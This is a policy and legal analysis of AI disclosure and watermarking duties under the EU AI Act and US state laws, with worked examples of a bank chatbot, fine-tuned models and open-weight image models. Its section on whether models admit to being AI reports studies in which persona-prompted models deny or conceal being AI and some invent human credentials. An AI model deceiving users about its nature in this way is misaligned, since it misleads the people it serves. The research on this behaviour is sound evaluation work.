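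The drafters said that marking at the model level would help companies building on a model to comply. Bontcheva and colleagues also recommended that system providers, including small ones, use models that already mark their output, which would keep costs down. Another argument, specific to text, is technical: the firm can't mark text well without the lab. Voluntary marking also had a poor record. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. Their audit came before the duty applied and before the large labs extended marking to their APIs, so it is a poor guide to the market today, but it suggests that many providers won't mark their output unless somebody makes them or does it for them.

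The strongest argument against a mandatory measure for model providers is legal. The Code is meant to help companies show that they comply with Article 50(2), which binds providers of systems but not companies that supply only models. The drafters said they took the Code's scope from the Act, and the measure went beyond that scope. It would also have bound only the labs that signed the Code, so a lab could have avoided the work by not signing, and the drafters needed the large labs to sign.

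Another drawback of marking everything at the model level is that the lab can't tell a grammar correction from a new article. Some critics also argue that a text watermark must make writing worse because it influences word choice. Bontcheva and her fellow chair Dino Pedreschi reject this, and Uuk reports that Bontcheva sees a loss of quality only in very short texts, which the 200-token threshold excludes. Anthropic also says its method has no practical effect on quality. The critics' argument is weak for Anthropic's method, which doesn't change the model's probabilities, and stronger for schemes that push the model towards certain words.

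Most of these objections are to marks that are always on, and would be much weaker against a duty to *offer* a watermark and a detector to every company that builds on the model. The lab would do the part only it can do, and the app company could switch the watermark on for newsletters and leave it off for grammar corrections. OpenAI's opt-in already works roughly like this for the watermark, though not yet for the text detector. Making the offer compulsory would probably take an amendment to the Act, similar to the clause that already obliges suppliers to help providers of high-risk systems.

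## Chatbots and agents that must identify themselves as AI

Suppose a bank buys a ready-made chatbot from a software company. The bank names it Emma, puts a photograph of a woman beside the chat window and instructs it to act as a mortgage adviser with ten years' experience. A customer could easily believe that Emma is a human employee of the bank.

When a bank puts a software company's chatbot on its website, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act makes the software company, as the system's provider, responsible for the notice telling customers they are dealing with AI. The bank is only a deployer and has no duty under Article 50(1), although it chose the chatbot's name, wrote its instructions and controls the page where it appears.

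### What the provider has to build in

The provider can choose how to give the notice, as long as people get it by the first interaction. An opening line such as "I'm Emma, the bank's AI system" would do. The European Commission considers several weaker options insufficient on their own:

- calling the chatbot an "assistant", since human assistants exist too
- a general banner saying that services on the website use AI
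- a technical statement that the system uses large language models
- a distinctive tone at the start of a phone call, without spoken words

One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled or become attached, such as with financial advice and AI companions. Emma may therefore have to repeat the notice during a long conversation about mortgages. The provider must also ensure that the chatbot discloses that it is an AI whenever a customer asks or seems confused.

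A provider can guarantee an opening disclosure more easily than an honest answer later in the conversation. If a bank deploys the chatbot, the provider's software can display the same greeting every time, whatever the bank wants. But when a customer later asks "Are you a real person?", a language model generates the answer, and its input includes the bank's instructions. If those instructions include "never admit to being a machine", the provider needs some way to override them.

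The bank could also hide the greeting by changing the code of its web page. The provider's duty covers the system as it put it on the market, so the provider could reasonably argue that the bank caused the failure. Article 50(1) gives authorities no claim against the bank. EU consumer law might, since it prohibits misleading commercial practices, but the authority would have to show that the practice was misleading, not just that a notice was missing.

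### Obvious cases and mixed replies

No notice is necessary if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where "almost no doubt" remains for an average member of the likely audience. People may know that chatbots exist without recognising that they are talking to one. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game if all its players can tell it is AI. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify, and neither does a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

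The exception doesn't cover Emma because anyone can open the bank's website, including children and elderly people. It could apply if the bank put the same software on its intranet for trained staff who knew they were using AI. The provider has to assess an audience that the bank chooses, so a provider that sells to many businesses would be wise to leave the notice on for all of them.

If Emma drafts a reply and an employee, as the customer's main contact, properly reviews and sends it, the customer is dealing with a person and needs no notice. If the chat switches between Emma and the employee, the AI's own replies need a notice. They also need one if an employee could step in but doesn't.

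This rule depends on whether the bank's employees actually review the drafts, which the provider can't easily see. An employee who reads and corrects each draft is reviewing it, but one who clicks "send" every three seconds probably isn't. The bank sets the workload and knows how long its employees spend on each reply. Yet if the review turns out to be a formality, Article 50(1) makes the provider responsible for the missing notice.

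### Agents that contact strangers

An AI agent carries out tasks for someone, such as booking a table or negotiating a contract, and may contact people who never chose to use it. Suppose one of the bank's customers tells an agent to dispute a card payment. The agent emails the bank, where Emma or a clerk, or both, may read the message.

The provider sold a general-purpose agent and couldn't have known that the agent would write to this bank. In point 31 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says that a provider that can't reliably determine in advance whether its agent will deal directly with people should design and instruct it to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The provider could therefore give the agent a general rule, such as putting an AI label at the top of every email, instead of predicting each encounter.

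*Part 1* (2026), the law firm William Fry's commentary on the draft Guidelines, observes that this moves the threshold from certain to plausible contact with a person. The wider rule makes sense because an unnecessary notice adds one line that only a machine reads, while a missing notice can mislead a clerk about who is making a request. Exchanges purely between machines, whose output isn't meant to reach a person, remain exempt.

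The Commission also wants the agent to disclose the person on whose behalf it is acting. The bank's clerk needs to know this before discussing anyone's account. But Article 50(1) only requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, so the legal basis for this disclosure is weaker. Some users may also not want to give their name yet, such as someone who sends an agent to ask divorce lawyers what they charge, and point 31 has no exception for such enquiries.

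The agent's provider doesn't know the name when it sells the product, so it has to build the agent to take the name from the user. But a fraudster can type any name. The Commission suggests verifiable credentials, such as those from the EU's digital identity wallets, which would let the bank check the agent's identity and its authority to act.

The agent must also identify itself to its own user, at each new interaction and at key steps such as authorising a payment. It must also tell the user when it relies on another AI system's output. If Emma had rejected the dispute, for example, the agent should tell the customer that the rejection came from an AI system.

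### State laws that bind the business

American states mostly put the duty on the business that uses the chatbot or offers it to the public. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, count eleven states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. Their list doesn't include Utah and Maine, which have their own disclosure rules.

| Law | Who must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | System provider | By the first interaction, unless the AI is obvious |
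| Utah, consumer transactions | Business using the AI | When a consumer clearly asks |
| Utah, regulated occupations | Person providing the service | Before or at the start of a high-risk interaction |
| Maine | Anyone using a chatbot in trade with consumers | If a reasonable consumer might think it is human |
| California, SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot platform | If a reasonable person would think it is human |

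In Maine, a bank whose chatbot has the name Emma and a photograph would have to tell customers that Emma is an AI, because the name and photograph could mislead a reasonable consumer. This duty would fall on the bank even if another company built the chatbot. Under the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), failing to give this notice violates the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act.

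Utah is more lenient. In a consumer transaction, the business doesn't have to disclose that it is using AI until someone makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are talking to a human or AI. Under Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), "Are you a real person?" would presumably count, but a remark about how quickly Emma types would not. The stricter rule for high-risk interactions, such as medical or financial advice, applies to people in occupations that Utah's Department of Commerce licenses or certifies, so it wouldn't automatically cover a bank. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a 2025 amendment narrowed both rules, and the law excludes sales of securities and insurance.

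A business can also avoid the risk entirely, because Utah gives it a safe harbour if its AI clearly discloses that it is AI at the start of the interaction and throughout. A violation can cost up to $2,500 in administrative fines, and disclosure costs little by comparison. The legal guide Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes the safe harbour as the "operational default". If Emma makes a statement that breaches Utah consumer law, the bank can't defend itself by pointing out that an AI made it.

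California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The enacted text excludes bots used only for customer service, so it doesn't cover Emma (LegiScan, *SB 243*, 2025). The governor approved a separate law on customer service chatbots on 28 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). An older California law applies to anyone who uses a bot to sell something or influence a vote, but only if they intend to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication. A bank could plausibly answer that it only wanted Emma to sound friendly. Disclosing that Emma is a bot would also remove liability under this law (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*).

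SB 243 lets injured users sue the operator for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington's law on AI companions goes further on disclosure. It requires the notice in all contexts, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), so an operator can't argue that nobody would have been misled.

In September 2026, California amended SB 243 through SB 1119. The amendment keeps the general notice but deletes the special rules for users the operator knows are minors, including a reminder every three hours. New child-safety rules replace them from July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows that operators who allow children will have to repeat the AI notice periodically during long conversations and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human.

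An operator that buys its chatbot from another company may be unable to change how the chatbot answers. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims therefore advises businesses that deploy other companies' chatbots to require compliance with SB 243 in their vendor contracts. A large bank can probably get such a clause, but a small business may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

### Whether models admit to being AI

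A language model could in principle disclose that it is an AI itself by answering honestly when asked, and researchers have tested how reliably models do so when given a human role.

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), Alex Diep of Google audited sixteen open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Diep tested each model with four professional personas and two neutral set-ups. In each conversation, the model answered four questions about the source and limits of its expertise, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" Fifty conversations for each combination of model and set-up produced 19,200 answers. Another AI model then judged whether each answer acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that it came from an AI.

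| Role in the instructions | Answers that acknowledged being AI |
|---|---|
| None, or an AI assistant | 99.8–99.9% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small-business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

On the first question, models playing financial advisers disclosed that they were AI only 35.4% of the time, so the overall rate for that persona may give a bank too much reassurance. Some models playing the neurosurgeon falsely claimed to have attended medical school and completed a surgical residency. Across the professional personas, disclosure rates ranged from 2.8% to 74.2% depending on the model. Model size explained little of the difference, so choosing a bigger model wouldn't have helped much.

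Diep then varied the neurosurgeon persona's instructions in a separate run, where the original wording produced disclosure in 22.7% of answers. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2%. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%, although the effect on individual models ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of almost 90. Telling the model that it was *roleplaying* a neurosurgeon lowered disclosure to 12.4%.

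One might object that none of these questions was directly about whether the speaker was an AI, and that the instructions explicitly gave the model a human career. Like an actor who stays in character, the model wasn't necessarily lying. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, addresses the first point by using direct questions. It tested six text models with twenty versions of questions such as "Are you a human?" under 35 sets of instructions, ten times each, for a total of 7,000 tests per model. It counted evasive answers as failures.

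With ordinary assistant instructions, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. A simple human persona cut the rate to under 50% in most of them, and an instruction to stay in character cut it further. When instructed not to say they were AI, every text model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of cases. The rate stayed below 25% even when "Always disclose you are AI when asked" was placed before these hostile instructions.

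Both studies tested models that are now old, and Diep tested no closed ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what Emma would do today. Gausen and colleagues also used only single questions in English, while real customers may ask again if they get a strange answer. The size of the drop between neutral and persona instructions is the result that matters for providers, because they learn very little about Emma if they test the chatbot without the bank's persona.

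Gausen and colleagues want developers to build disclosure into the model, so that it honestly says it is an AI whenever someone asks. They argue that a business can leave out an on-screen notice but can't remove a model's behaviour by itself. In their experiment, however, a single sentence of instructions removed that behaviour. Their argument therefore supports training models to resist such instructions, for example by treating tone and expertise as adjustable but disclosure as fixed.

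Even if a model always disclosed that it was an AI when asked, people who never ask would not find out. If one customer in five asks Emma whether she is human and the model discloses that it is an AI half the time, only one customer in ten finds out this way. A notice at the start appears for everyone, although some will overlook it. Disclosure on request is more useful as a supplement to the notice, particularly on the telephone, where no label stays in view, and for users of companion apps who don't want constant reminders.

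The system provider can add this layer without the lab's help, which a text watermark would require. It can run a filter that recognises questions about identity and replaces the model's reply with a fixed answer. Such filters make mistakes, and people can trick them, but if the provider runs the filter on its own servers, the bank can't tamper with it.

### The labs' own terms

Labs can also require disclosure by contract. In early 2025, Anthropic's usage policy required customers with consumer-facing chatbots or agents to tell people they were interacting with AI. OpenAI's policy for API customers had a similar rule, with an exception where the AI was obvious from context. Google's prohibited-use policy was narrower and banned deceptive claims that generated content was created solely by a human. Anthropic's rule was the strictest for a business like the bank. Under Google's wording, the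 bank could have argued that a human name isn't a claim about who wrote each message.

There is little public evidence of how the labs enforce such rules. In January 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had suspended the developer of a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate. But OpenAI acted under its rules on political campaigning and impersonation, and the chatbot did tell people it was AI.

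A lab could search its customers' instructions for phrases such as "never say you are an AI", if its privacy commitments allow this. It can't see the web page around the chat, so it doesn't know whether the bank shows a notice there. A lab that finds a breach can close the account, but it may not want to lose a large customer, and closing the account doesn't compensate the people the chatbot misled.

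### Who should owe the notice

Calabresi's "cheapest cost avoider" test doesn't settle whether the software company or the bank should make the disclosure, because one line of text costs either of them almost nothing and other differences between them matter more.

The software company can build the notice once for thousands of businesses, including small ones that have never heard of Article 50. It can also place the notice outside the model, so that it still appears when the model adopts a persona. For agents, a duty on the provider is nearly essential, because the person who sends an agent to dispute a payment is often a private individual who won't read the law first.

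The bank, by contrast, knows the persona, the page, the audience and how carefully its employees review drafts. If people trust Emma more when they think she is human, the bank is also the party most likely to gain from that mistake. Authorities can find it easily. A law that binds only the software company leaves the bank free to undo the company's work, at least until consumer law is enforced against the bank.

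The better arrangement requires the provider to build in a notice that is on by default and forbids the business from removing it or instructing the chatbot to deny being AI. Article 50(1) imposes only the provider's duty. The laws of Utah and Maine and California's SB 243 impose a duty only on the business or operator, which then has to negotiate for a product that can comply.

Neither half helps when the company that builds the chatbot is dishonest. A fraudster who rents a model to build a fake bank adviser is the system provider and will ignore the duty. The lab is then the only honest party in the chain, which is the best argument for requiring it to train models to disclose that they are AI. This requirement would make fraud through rented models harder, but it would do much less against a fraudster who downloads an open-weight model and trains that behavior out of it.

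## A model fine-tuned and sold under a new name

Fine-tuning is further training that specialises an existing model or changes its behaviour. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a language model with 70 billion parameters (weights) on travel writing and sells the result as a writing assistant called Wayfarer, so that customers see only the new name.

Under EU law, the maker of Wayfarer is the provider of an AI *system* because it offers the changed system under its own name, so it has the notice and marking duties of Article 50. It is almost certainly not the provider of a new general-purpose *model*, which would bring documentation duties. That is a separate test, which depends mainly on how much computing the fine-tuning took.

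### The one-third test for model providers

The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover this. They are separate from the Commission's Guidelines on Article 50 and, like them, non-binding. Under the 2025 guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, as an indicator. The modifier normally counts as a provider if its own training used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

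For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token that the model processes three times counts three times. If the original developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and the firm tunes it on one billion, then

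$$C_\text{original} \approx 6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24},$$

$$C_\text{tuning} \approx 6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{9} = 4.2 \times 10^{20}.$$

The tuning took one fifteen-thousandth of the original compute. Since $P$ is the same in both lines, the ratio depends only on the number of tokens, and the firm would need to tune on more than five trillion to cross the threshold. At the chip speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples, eight chips could finish Wayfarer's tuning in about 30 hours, while a thousand chips would need about seven weeks to reach the threshold.

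The firm may not know how much compute the original took to train. According to a European Commission Q&A page, developers have to document their computational resources for the authorities, but the page doesn't list this among the facts they owe to companies that build on the model. If the firm can't reasonably be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP otherwise.

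| Wayfarer's tuning and the thresholds | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Actual tuning | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 billion |
| Fixed threshold, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |
| One third of the original's compute | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
| Fixed threshold, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion |

The original model's training compute was $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, below the $10^{25}$ above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless the Commission has designated it as a systemic-risk model anyway, a firm that can't find out or estimate that compute faces a threshold 63 times lower than the one for a firm that can. A developer that publishes its model's parameter and token counts therefore helps fine-tuners by letting them estimate the compute.

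The Commission's AI Act Service Desk still listed the same thresholds in spring 2026. It calls the test "primarily forward-looking" because few modifications currently meet it.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for such models.

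None of this includes a general duty to mark output, but crossing the threshold can change who enforces Article 50. A fine-tuner that crosses it would provide both the model and the system, so the AI Office could take over its supervision from a national authority.

A company can also fine-tune a model without holding its weights, by uploading examples to a lab's API. In a footnote to the 2025 guidelines, the Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If the lab keeps the tuned weights on its servers, it may therefore count as the modifier, even though its customer chose all the examples.

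### The own-name test for Article 50

Article 50 has no compute threshold. The European Commission, in point 11 of its Guidelines on the article, gives the example of a company that modifies an existing generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. That company becomes the provider of the new system, and the original provider remains responsible only for the original system.

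The bank with the chatbot called Emma doesn't have to give customers the AI-interaction notice while it is only a deployer. Under this test, if the bank trains the chatbot on a few thousand old customer chats and launches the result under its own name, it probably becomes the provider and has to give the notice. The software company remains responsible for the version it sold.

The Commission doesn't say how small a modification can be and still count. New training data is only an example, so a long set of instructions or a link to the bank's document archive might count too. Either can change a chatbot's answers as much as light fine-tuning. A bank that wants to remain a deployer has a reason to prefer those methods, whether or not they work best.

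*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that relies on a similar distinction. Unique AI, a Swiss firm, sells banks and insurers a platform that runs on commercial products such as OpenAI's models. It sees itself as a distributor rather than a provider in its usual set-up, partly because it adds prompts and document search without altering the language model. This is a good argument that Unique AI isn't a *model* provider, but a weaker one that it isn't a provider under Article 50, because a company can build a new system around an unchanged model.

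The name matters too, because a reseller that fine-tunes a chatbot but keeps the original brand doesn't fit the example in point 11, and the original company never released the tuned version. Trademark law may prevent some of these cases. Article 25 has separate rules for modifying and rebranding high-risk systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes, for example, that a company whose change makes a system high-risk may become its provider.

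### What the next company may not find out

Suppose the maker of Wayfarer stops selling an app and only rents the tuned model to app companies. Article 50 doesn't apply to it, because it no longer supplies a system. It is also far below the one-third threshold, so in the Commission's view it isn't a model provider either.

| What the company does | Model provider? | System provider? |
|---|---|---|
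| Tunes on a billion tokens and sells an app under its own name | No | Yes |
| Tunes on a billion tokens and only rents out the model | No | No |
| Trains with more than a third of the original compute and sells an app under its own name | Yes | Yes |
| Trains with more than a third of the original compute and only rents out the model | Yes | No |

The firm in the second row has no duty under either set of rules to tell its customers what it changed. An app company that builds on the tuned model still has to mark its output. It may be entitled to documentation from the original developer, but only documentation of the model before it was tuned.

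Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The channel won't help this app company much, because the fine-tuner hasn't broken any rule. A contract can close this gap in the rules, and *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, outlines contractual approaches for providers and licensees. Endal and colleagues describe a cautious policy under which companies document every adaptation, even when they don't have to.

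The missing information matters for marking. A model tuned to write in one house style may have fewer plausible words to choose from, which may make its text watermark harder to detect. Further training may also weaken any signal the original developer trained into the weights. The developer's test results are therefore poor evidence about the tuned model, and somebody has to run the tests again.

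Fine-tuning can also affect whether a model discloses that it is an AI. Suppose a firm trains a customer service model on a million old chats in which human employees introduce themselves by name and mention their colleagues. The model may learn to do the same, even if nobody intended it. Diep's experiments showed that a human persona in the instructions can sharply reduce disclosure, and fine-tuning could build such a persona into the weights. At 500 tokens per chat, this training would use one thirty-thousandth of the compute of the original training run on 15 trillion tokens, so it would fall far below the threshold in the one-third test.

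If the fine-tuner sells a finished chatbot, Article 50(1) deals with this problem reasonably well, because the fine-tuner must make sure people are told they are talking to an AI, whatever the model has learned to say about itself. If the fine-tuner only rents out the model, that duty falls on an app company that may not know about the million chats.

### Naming the base model

Wayfarer's customers might want to know which model is inside it. Article 50 requires companies to disclose that AI is involved, but not whose AI it is, and the voluntary Code of Practice leaves naming the base model optional.

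The base model's name would mean little to a tourist reading a hotel description, but it is more useful to a business customer that wants to check the model's known weaknesses or avoid certain suppliers. It could also help someone check a text for a watermark when they don't know which detector to use. However, a company may have good commercial reasons not to reveal its suppliers, and after a lot of further training, the base model's name may be a poor guide to how the product behaves.

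Some model developers require attribution through their licences. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, for instance, requires companies that offer products containing the model to display "Built with Llama". A company that distributes a model it fine-tuned from Llama must also put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name, so it could not call the model just "Wayfarer".

The Chinese company Moonshot AI chose a narrower clause for its model Kimi K2.5. According to *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, the clause applies only to products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than about $20 million in monthly revenue. Intelligibberish's *Cursor's Composer 2 Beats Claude on Coding* (2026) reports that such products must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in their user interface.

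Attribution clauses are compatible with the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models, which free developers from some documentation duties if their model doesn't pose systemic risk. But under the 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it restricts use above a certain number of users, for example by requiring an additional licence. Moonshot's clause is hard to classify because it applies only to large users but requires only attribution from them, which the Commission allows. It would be odd for a developer to lose the exemptions because it requires attribution from fewer companies.

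Licences are an unreliable way to inform the public. They exist to protect the developer's interests, and the developer can waive a clause or decide not to enforce it. A customer who would have liked to know the original model's name usually can't enforce the clause.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026), discussion soon turned from the model's performance and low price to its origin.

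Intelligibberish reports that a developer discovered this within hours by inspecting the traffic between Cursor and its servers, where the model's identifier appeared in plain text and contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. Cursor confirmed the model's origin, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", as WhyOps reports.

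In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". WhyOps puts Cursor's revenue at about eight times the display clause's threshold, but it isn't publicly clear whether the partnership released Cursor from the clause.

The case is also a rare example of a modification that probably crosses the one-third threshold. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports Cursor executive Lee Robinson's estimate that Kimi K2.5 accounted for roughly 25% of the total compute used for Composer 2. By that estimate, Cursor's own training would have used three times as much compute as the base model, or nine times the threshold.

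Some of that compute may not count. Cursor relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Unless a model poses systemic risk, the 2025 guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights, and it's unclear how much of the compute for the attempts qualifies. But Cursor would cross the threshold if just over a ninth of its own compute counted. It could also argue that a coding model is too specialised to be general-purpose, but that would be difficult because the base model is general and the Commission treats code as a form of text.

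If Cursor is a model provider, it may also have systemic-risk duties. A company that starts from existing weights must count the compute used to train them toward the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold. By Robinson's figure, Composer 2's total compute is four times its base model's, so it would pass the threshold if Kimi K2.5 took more than $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train.

Yet even the full set of model duties would not have required Cursor to tell its users that it had built on Kimi K2.5. The documentation goes to the AI Office on request and to companies that build on the model. The public summary covers training data, and a company that modifies a model has to summarize only the data it added. Cursor's users learned about the base model because Cursor left an identifier in its network traffic.

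### Whether compute is a good measure

The main argument for the one-third test is that companies can apply it themselves. A firm knows roughly how much computing it will pay for, so it can work out its legal position before it starts training. A "significant change in capabilities" would be much harder to predict. The test also spares small businesses. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that many European companies modify existing models and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

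Setting the threshold relative to the original model also makes sense. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed threshold would cover modest changes to large models but miss extensive changes to small ones.

The main argument against the test is that compute measures how much a company trained the model, not what the model learned. Endal and colleagues object that the test can miss modifications that use little compute but have large effects, and that companies often lack the information to calculate it. The fine-tuning that taught the customer service model to pass as human is one such modification. The test may also miss gradual changes. If one company adds 20% of the original compute and another later adds 20% more, neither crosses the threshold alone, although the model has had 40% more training.

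Under the 2025 guidelines, the threshold is only indicative, and a modifier that stays below it can still become a provider if the model changes significantly. But the Commission's question-and-answer page describes the test as if it were a fixed rule, with modifiers becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. A small firm that reads this page will reasonably conclude that it has nothing to document.

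A high threshold is defensible for the full set of model duties, since making every company that tunes a model for a few hours write a copyright policy would be wasteful, but it is much harder to defend for basic facts that the next company in the chain needs. Lawmakers could require anyone who commercially supplies a fine-tuned model to state which model they started from, what kind of data they added, and whether, after tuning, they tested the model's marking and its answers about being an AI. The fine-tuner already knows all this and could write it down in an afternoon. A fine-tuner that wants to keep its supplier secret could give the name to business customers in confidence.

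## Models whose weights anyone can download

In August 2022, the British company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Anyone could download the weights and run the model at home. The release included a script that put an invisible watermark in each picture, but people could run the weights with other software that added no watermark.

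The team at Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes the FLUX image models, had previously worked on Stable Diffusion, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation with FLUX* (2026). The company's current open-weight model came out in October. It has 5.6 billion parameters, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), small enough for a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. It produces a picture in under nine seconds on a GeForce RTX 4070, a gaming card.

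Under Article 50 of the AI Act, a company that turns downloadable weights into a product has to mark the pictures the product generates. When a private person runs the weights at home, there may be nobody who has to mark or label anything.

### Why a separate marking step is optional

A separate watermark encoder such as Google's SynthID doesn't change the model's weights, so the model works without it. A company that runs the model on its own servers decides whether to use the encoder, but anyone who downloads the weights can make that decision themselves.

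The model card for an earlier release, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, shows this in practice. The company's own code for running the model includes "an example of pixel-layer watermarking", and the repository links to the C2PA standard for signed metadata. Only the company's API signs the pictures. The model also runs in Diffusers and ComfyUI, two widely used programs from other developers. The card's sample code for Diffusers loads the weights, makes a picture and saves it without marking it. Someone who copies that sample can omit the watermark without meaning to evade anything, and may never learn that one was available.

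A licence can require a step that the software can't enforce. People who run the larger FLUX.2 klein 9B under its non-commercial licence must use filters or manual review to catch illegal content. The 4B model has the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and change the model freely, so its developer only encourages users to use filters. A licence could require marking too, but the developer would rarely find out whether somebody at home complied.

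Licensing weights to known customers gives a developer more control. In *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), Black Forest Labs offers its newest model through an API and invites companies to license FLUX weights for their own hardware. It knows who these customers are and can require marking in their contracts.

### Building the watermark into the weights

Stable Diffusion and many later image models have two main parts. A generator turns random noise, step by step, into a compressed version of a picture, and a decoder expands this into pixels. Researchers have trained watermarks into both parts.

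The best-known method for building a watermark into the decoder is Stable Signature, which the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes. The developer first trains one network to hide a string of bits in pictures and another, the extractor, to read it. It then trains the decoder further until the extractor finds the same chosen string in every picture the decoder produces. A person who downloads this decoder gets marked pictures without running any marking code.

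Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, put a 64-bit mark in the generator instead. They trained a network $W$ that adds a small change to the compressed picture $z$:

$$z_w = z + \epsilon\, W(z, m),$$

where $m$ is the string of bits and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the mark. They then continued the generator's training on marked versions $z_w$, so that it learned to produce marked pictures by itself.

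This worked almost as well as a separate marking step. After edits such as cropping and compression, the extractor read 94.8% of the bits correctly, compared with 95.2% for the separate step, and picture quality was slightly better. A version in the decoder reached 96.8%. For a second generator, which builds a picture from a sequence of tokens, the extra training took 50 GPU-hours, or about an hour and a half on the team's 32 chips. Training the watermarking networks beforehand takes additional computing. Both generators were research models that made small pictures, so a developer of a model like FLUX would need more computing.

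A developer can't build just any existing watermark into a model, though. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained a decoder to imitate a watermark designed for finished pictures, the extractor read only 51% of the watermark's bits correctly, no better than guessing. Forcing the mark in more strongly raised this to 93% but made the pictures visibly worse by the standard quality measure.

Built-in marks can also conflict with marks that companies add later. An app company that builds on a marked open model might add its own watermark to be safe. In the tests, a second watermark lowered the share of correctly read bits in the first by seven to eight percentage points on average for one generator and by less than one point for the other. The app company would need to test the two marks together.

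A developer can train a language model to imitate its own watermarked output, so that ordinary sampling already favours the words the detector looks for. *OpenMarkX* (2025) is a platform for adding and testing such watermarks in open models.

### How long a built-in watermark lasts

People download open models largely to change them. FLUX 3 Image Klein comes in a base version meant for fine-tuning, and a shop might train it on its own product photos. If those photos lack the watermark, the model may gradually unlearn it, even though nobody at the shop intends this.

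Rebuffi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their marked generators on a small set of unmarked pictures. The extractor then read 65% to 82% of the bits correctly. A picture with no watermark would score about 50%. If the 64 bits read from such a picture match like independent coin tosses, the binomial formula for green tokens gives the chance that it would score this well by luck.

| Generator and further training | Bits read correctly | Unmarked pictures that would match as well by luck |
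|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, mild | 82% (about 52 of 64) | 1 in 4.4 million |
| Token-based, mild | 76% (about 49) | 1 in 82,000 |
| Diffusion, stronger | 70% (about 45) | 1 in 1,300 |
| Token-based, stronger | 65% (about 42) | 1 in 120 |

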